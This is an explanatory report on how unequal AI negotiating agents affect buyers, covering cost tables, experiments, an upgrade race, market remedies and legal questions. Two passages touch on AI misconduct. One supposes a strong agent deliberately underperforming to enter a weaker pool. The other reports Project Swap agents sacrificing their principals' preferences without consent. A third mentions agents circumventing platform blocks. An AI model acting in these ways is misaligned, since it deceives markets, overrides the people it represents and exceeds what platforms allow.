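*The Automated but Risky Game* estimated that buyers with weak agents pay roughly 2% more when the seller has a strong one. A household that negotiates $20,000 of spending in a year, such as a car and some building work, would pay about $400 more. If a better agent costs an extra $20 a month ($240 a year) and removes the whole disadvantage, upgrading saves the household about $160 a year.

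| Negotiated spending per year | Cost of a 2% disadvantage | Net gain from a $240 upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $40 | −$200 |
| $12,000 | $240 | $0 |
| $20,000 | $400 | +$160 |
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 | +$19,760 |

A flat subscription therefore favours whoever has the most spending to negotiate, even when everyone pays the same price. The household in the top row would be right to keep its cheap agent, but it would keep losing small sums to merchants with better ones. Charging per negotiation would weaken this effect.

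The 2% figure is uncertain because it comes from old models that could see the retail price as they bargained. In Project Deal, the buyer's model shifted the price by about 12% of the mean, which would cost the same household about $2,400. But Project Deal involved second-hand goods, which have no standard price, so agents had more room to haggle than they would over most purchases.

A household would struggle to detect a 2% loss. If the prices it pays vary around each item's typical price with a standard deviation of 10%, a conventional test would need about 390 purchases with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Unlike a large purchasing department, a family cannot run that test. In Anthropic's survey after Project Deal, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. Paying customers would learn little from their own purchases about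 which agent was worth the money.

### Reasons to expect less harm

A weak agent may still be better than none. Suppose a customer who never haggles would pay $1,000 for a washing machine, a cheap agent would get it for $960 and a premium agent for $940. The customer with the cheap agent pays $20 more than one with the premium agent, but $40 less than with no agent. Sharp and colleagues accept that cheap agents could reduce inequality by comparing prices, flagging deceptive offers and providing help that used to require an expensive expert. They also think a "good-enough" tier might serve most needs if further gains in capability bring smaller and smaller benefits.

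This reply has two problems. First, some firm-level studies have found that AI raises the productivity of less experienced staff, but those staff used it as a tool, and Sharp and colleagues doubt that the effect would hold for agents that run whole tasks. Second, shops may raise their list prices because they expect every customer to haggle. If they do, the cheap agent's discount may only restore the old price, and a customer without an agent will pay more than before.

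Competition should also help weak agents, since they can turn to another partner, but many agents in Magentic Marketplace took the first offer they received. More capable agents can enlarge the surplus, but the weaker side may not benefit. In the supply-chain study, a stronger opponent raised the joint profit but left the weaker agent's principal with less.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied a different gap, between people who use an AI system and people in the same group who do not. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player valued the colours differently and knew only their own values. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two decided privately whether to accept.

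Each player played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Advisor" suggested moves that the player could edit. A "Coach" commented on moves that the player had drafted. A "Delegate" moved for the player, who could not change or veto its decision. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

| Help available to the group | Change in share of possible surplus | p-value | p-value corrected for three comparisons |
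|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 points | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| Coach | +2.6 points | 0.506 | 1.000 |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 0.033 | 0.100 |

The changes are relative to groups in an earlier experiment who played without AI and obtained 53.7% of the possible surplus. Only the Delegate seems to have helped, yet 44% of players said they would choose the Advisor for another game and only 19% said they would choose the Delegate. Zhu and colleagues think people diluted the model's advice. Players edited 29% of the offers they requested from the Advisor, more often making the trade smaller than larger, and only 30.5% of those who consulted the Coach changed their offer. The 60-second limit on each turn may also have mattered, since the model took over ten seconds to answer, which left players less time to consider its advice.

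In the Delegate games, players who made all their own proposals earned 21.8% of the possible surplus on average, while those who used the Delegate earned 20.1%. People in the groups without AI earned 17.9%. These figures are weak evidence that the agents did not enrich their users at the expense of everyone else. The gain for non-users could be due to chance (p = 0.16 after correction), and good bargainers may have been more likely to play for themselves. The researchers also did not randomly assign access to AI, because the groups without it came from the earlier experiment. Every user had the same model, so the results do not show what happens when a strong agent meets a weak one.

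### The upgrade race

An agent's value to its buyer depends on which agents other people buy, as *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out. Suppose two firms regularly negotiate with each other. Upgrading its agent costs a firm c a year and wins it g from the other firm. The table shows one firm's result.

| | The other firm keeps its agent | The other firm upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its agent | 0 | −g |
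| This firm upgrades | g − c | −c |

If g is greater than c, upgrading is better in both columns, so both firms upgrade. Their advantages then cancel out, and each ends up c worse off than if neither had upgraded. With g at $400 and c at $240, each firm pays $240 a year for no advantage, but a firm that didn't upgrade while its rival did would lose $400. The agents' providers collect $480 a year and can prompt another round of upgrades by releasing a better model.

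Upgrades can also create value. Suppose each upgrade adds s to the joint surplus and the firms share that gain equally. Upgrading is then worth g + s/2 − c to a firm, whatever the other firm does. If both upgrade, each ends up with s − c. The next table keeps g at $400 and c at $240.

| Value that each upgrade creates (s) | What a firm gains by choosing to upgrade | Each firm's result if both upgrade |
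|---|---|---|
| $0 | +$160 | −$240 |
| $100 | +$210 | −$140 |
| $300 | +$310 | +$60 |

Firms upgrade in all three cases, but they benefit only in the last, where s exceeds c. Firms can also fail to buy upgrades that would benefit them both. If an upgrade created $300 of value but took nothing from the other side, each firm would gain only $150 from its own $240 upgrade. Neither would buy it, although each would be $60 better off if both did.

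In the supply-chain study, when GPT-5.2 replaced one of two copies of GPT-5-mini, joint profit rose by $60 to $70 and the other side lost more than $90, so the upgraded side gained about $160. A firm would therefore pay up to about $160 per negotiation for an upgrade that created less than half that value. The computation for a few rounds of bargaining costs far less than $60, so this upgrade would probably still leave the two firms better off combined. Waste is more likely when firms pay for specialised training, or simulate hundreds of replies before every offer, only to match an opponent that does the same.

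### Remedies

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", the idea that justice requires everyone to have an agent good enough to be useful, even if some people can afford better ones. They leave open whether a government should offer its own agent or subsidise private ones, and warn that relying on a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition. In the supply-chain results, limit violations nearly disappeared one tier above the baseline models, which suggests setting the minimum there. That modest improvement in the worst agents could prevent most outright losses. Merchants could still buy agents above the minimum, so they would keep competing for better ones.

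**Disclosure of quality.** Providers could run their free and paid agents through the same test purchases and publish the average price each one paid. This would give households information they can't get from their own few purchases. Sharp and colleagues suggest tracking the gap between free and premium agents on standard tasks for a similar reason. A chat rating would be a poor substitute, since a small model trained to negotiate can beat a far more capable general one. Disclosure would let customers replace a weak agent, but merchants who learned that an agent was weak could hold out for a higher price.

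A marketplace could let agents trade only with others of similar capability. This would have helped GPT-5-mini in the supply-chain study, where it earned more against its own copy than against GPT-5.2. But very weak agents sometimes need a capable partner to reach a deal at all, as Llama-3.1-8B seemed to in *AgenticPay*. Separate pools also leave everyone with fewer partners, and a strong agent could perform badly on purpose to enter the weak pool. A customer who wants to buy from a particular retailer would still have to deal with that retailer's agent, however capable it is, unless the marketplace supplies the same model to both sides.

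**Posted prices.** If the seller sets one price for everybody, a buyer's agent needs no bargaining skill. In the earlier example with three buyers, a single price left the buyers as a group better off than a skilled haggler did, but one of them went without the item. A posted price also doesn't help the agent find the right product or ignore fake reviews, which some models in Magentic Marketplace could not do.

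A second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, rewards truthful bids. Suppose a buyer values a lamp at $45 and the best rival bid is $30. By bidding $45, the buyer wins and pays $30. A bid of $40 would win at the same price, and a bid of $28 would lose a lamp worth $15 more than its price. Bidding above $45 can only change the result by winning the lamp for more than it is worth. An honest bid is the best choice whatever the others do, so a clever agent has no advantage over a simple one that knows its principal's value. The auction needs several bidders, though, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem limits what any procedure can achieve for a single buyer and seller.

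Many allocations depend on preferences instead of prices. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), language model agents matched workers with jobs and children with schools or nurseries, either by negotiating freely or by submitting their preferences to a central procedure. In one such procedure, deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to its first choice, each school provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, and rejected applicants try their next choice until there are no new rejections. Applicants cannot gain by misstating their preferences under this procedure.

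The central procedures were generally more efficient than free negotiation and left fewer cases in which two parties would both have preferred each other to the partners they got. The agents also reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments, but they did not always respond to incentives as theory predicts. Under top trading cycles, a procedure that finds circular trades like the three-way book swap, agents gain nothing by lying. Yet it did not always produce more honest reports than a variant of deferred acceptance under which lying can help. Hoshino and colleagues compared market rules, not stronger and weaker agents, but their results suggest that a weak agent could do well under a good procedure if it knows what its principal wants.

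An auction run in dollars still favours richer users, even when every bid is honest. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) therefore consider auctions in which every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. If two people compete for delivery slots with 100 credits each, the one who cares more about Saturday can outbid the other for it and accept a worse slot on another day. One agent may still spend its credits better than the other, so the auction would also need rules that make good bidding easy.

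### Fair advocacy and the law

A market's rules do not settle how hard an agent should push for its own principal. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers protect a client's interests while keeping the outcome fair. The newspaper relied on two people who knew the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) describes the problem as how a machine can be loyal to its client without overpowering the other party.

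According to the report, Anthropic was considering norms for negotiations between models, including how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of its opponent. The company had also explored having users sign a document that confirms the agent's task and the rules it must follow.

The rules for lawyers are only a partial model for negotiating agents. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid a lawyer to make false statements of material fact to the other side, but a statement about the price a client would accept ordinarily doesn't count as a statement of material fact. An agent following these rules could bluff about its reservation price but could not invent a rival offer. However, the rules are based on the assumption that the other side can look after itself, which may not be true of a customer using a free AI agent.

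Loyalty and fairness can conflict, as they did in Project Swap. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough did slightly better for their principals, while some cooperative agents deliberately accepted books their principals had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. This helped the group, but the principals who received those books had not necessarily agreed to the sacrifice. A norm of restraint would protect weaker agents only if the principals of stronger agents accepted it, and a firm that wants the best price may choose a provider whose agents show no restraint.

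Some existing law applies to models that transact on people's behalf, although Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for them "simply don't exist yet". In most US states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets two electronic agents form a contract even if no person reviews it, so a buyer probably cannot cancel a purchase just because the seller had a better agent. Consumer law prohibits deception, so it could cover a merchant's agent that lies about a product, but not one that only bargains well.

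Sharp and colleagues also say that existing law handles a single, clearly defined wrong better than many small disadvantages that add up. A customer who overpays by $20 on a $1,000 purchase is unlikely to sue, even if the same thing happens twenty times a year. Gilbert + Tobin leave it to companies, regulators and courts to decide what fair dealing between unequal agents means.

US law is more developed on whether an agent may use a website at all. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, explain that platforms can ban agents in their terms of service and block them by technical means. If an agent gets around the block, the platform can sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a dispute over the AI company's access to Amazon's site, a court has issued a preliminary injunction. Pattison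 and colleagues see the ruling as the beginnings of a standard that requires an agent to have permission from both its user and the platform.

Older cases about automated traffic could also affect principals who send out many agents. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped an auction-comparison company from collecting eBay's listings with a program that produced about 1.5% of the site's daily traffic. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a court rejected a similar claim because the defendant's mass emails had not damaged or impaired Intel's servers.

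Competition offers little protection to a buyer whose agent cannot reach other sellers, so access matters to the weaker party. Kern points out that car dealers can put a customer at a disadvantage by withholding prices, even if the customer's agent is very capable. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should ordinarily be able to use it through an agent, and that platforms should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, using the mildest means available.

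They would also require platforms to disclose how they treat agents, and agents to disclose their purpose and whom they represent. The requirement on agents could weaken the bargaining position of the customers it is meant to help, because a merchant who knows which customer an agent represents may be able to look up what that customer paid before and refuse to accept less.
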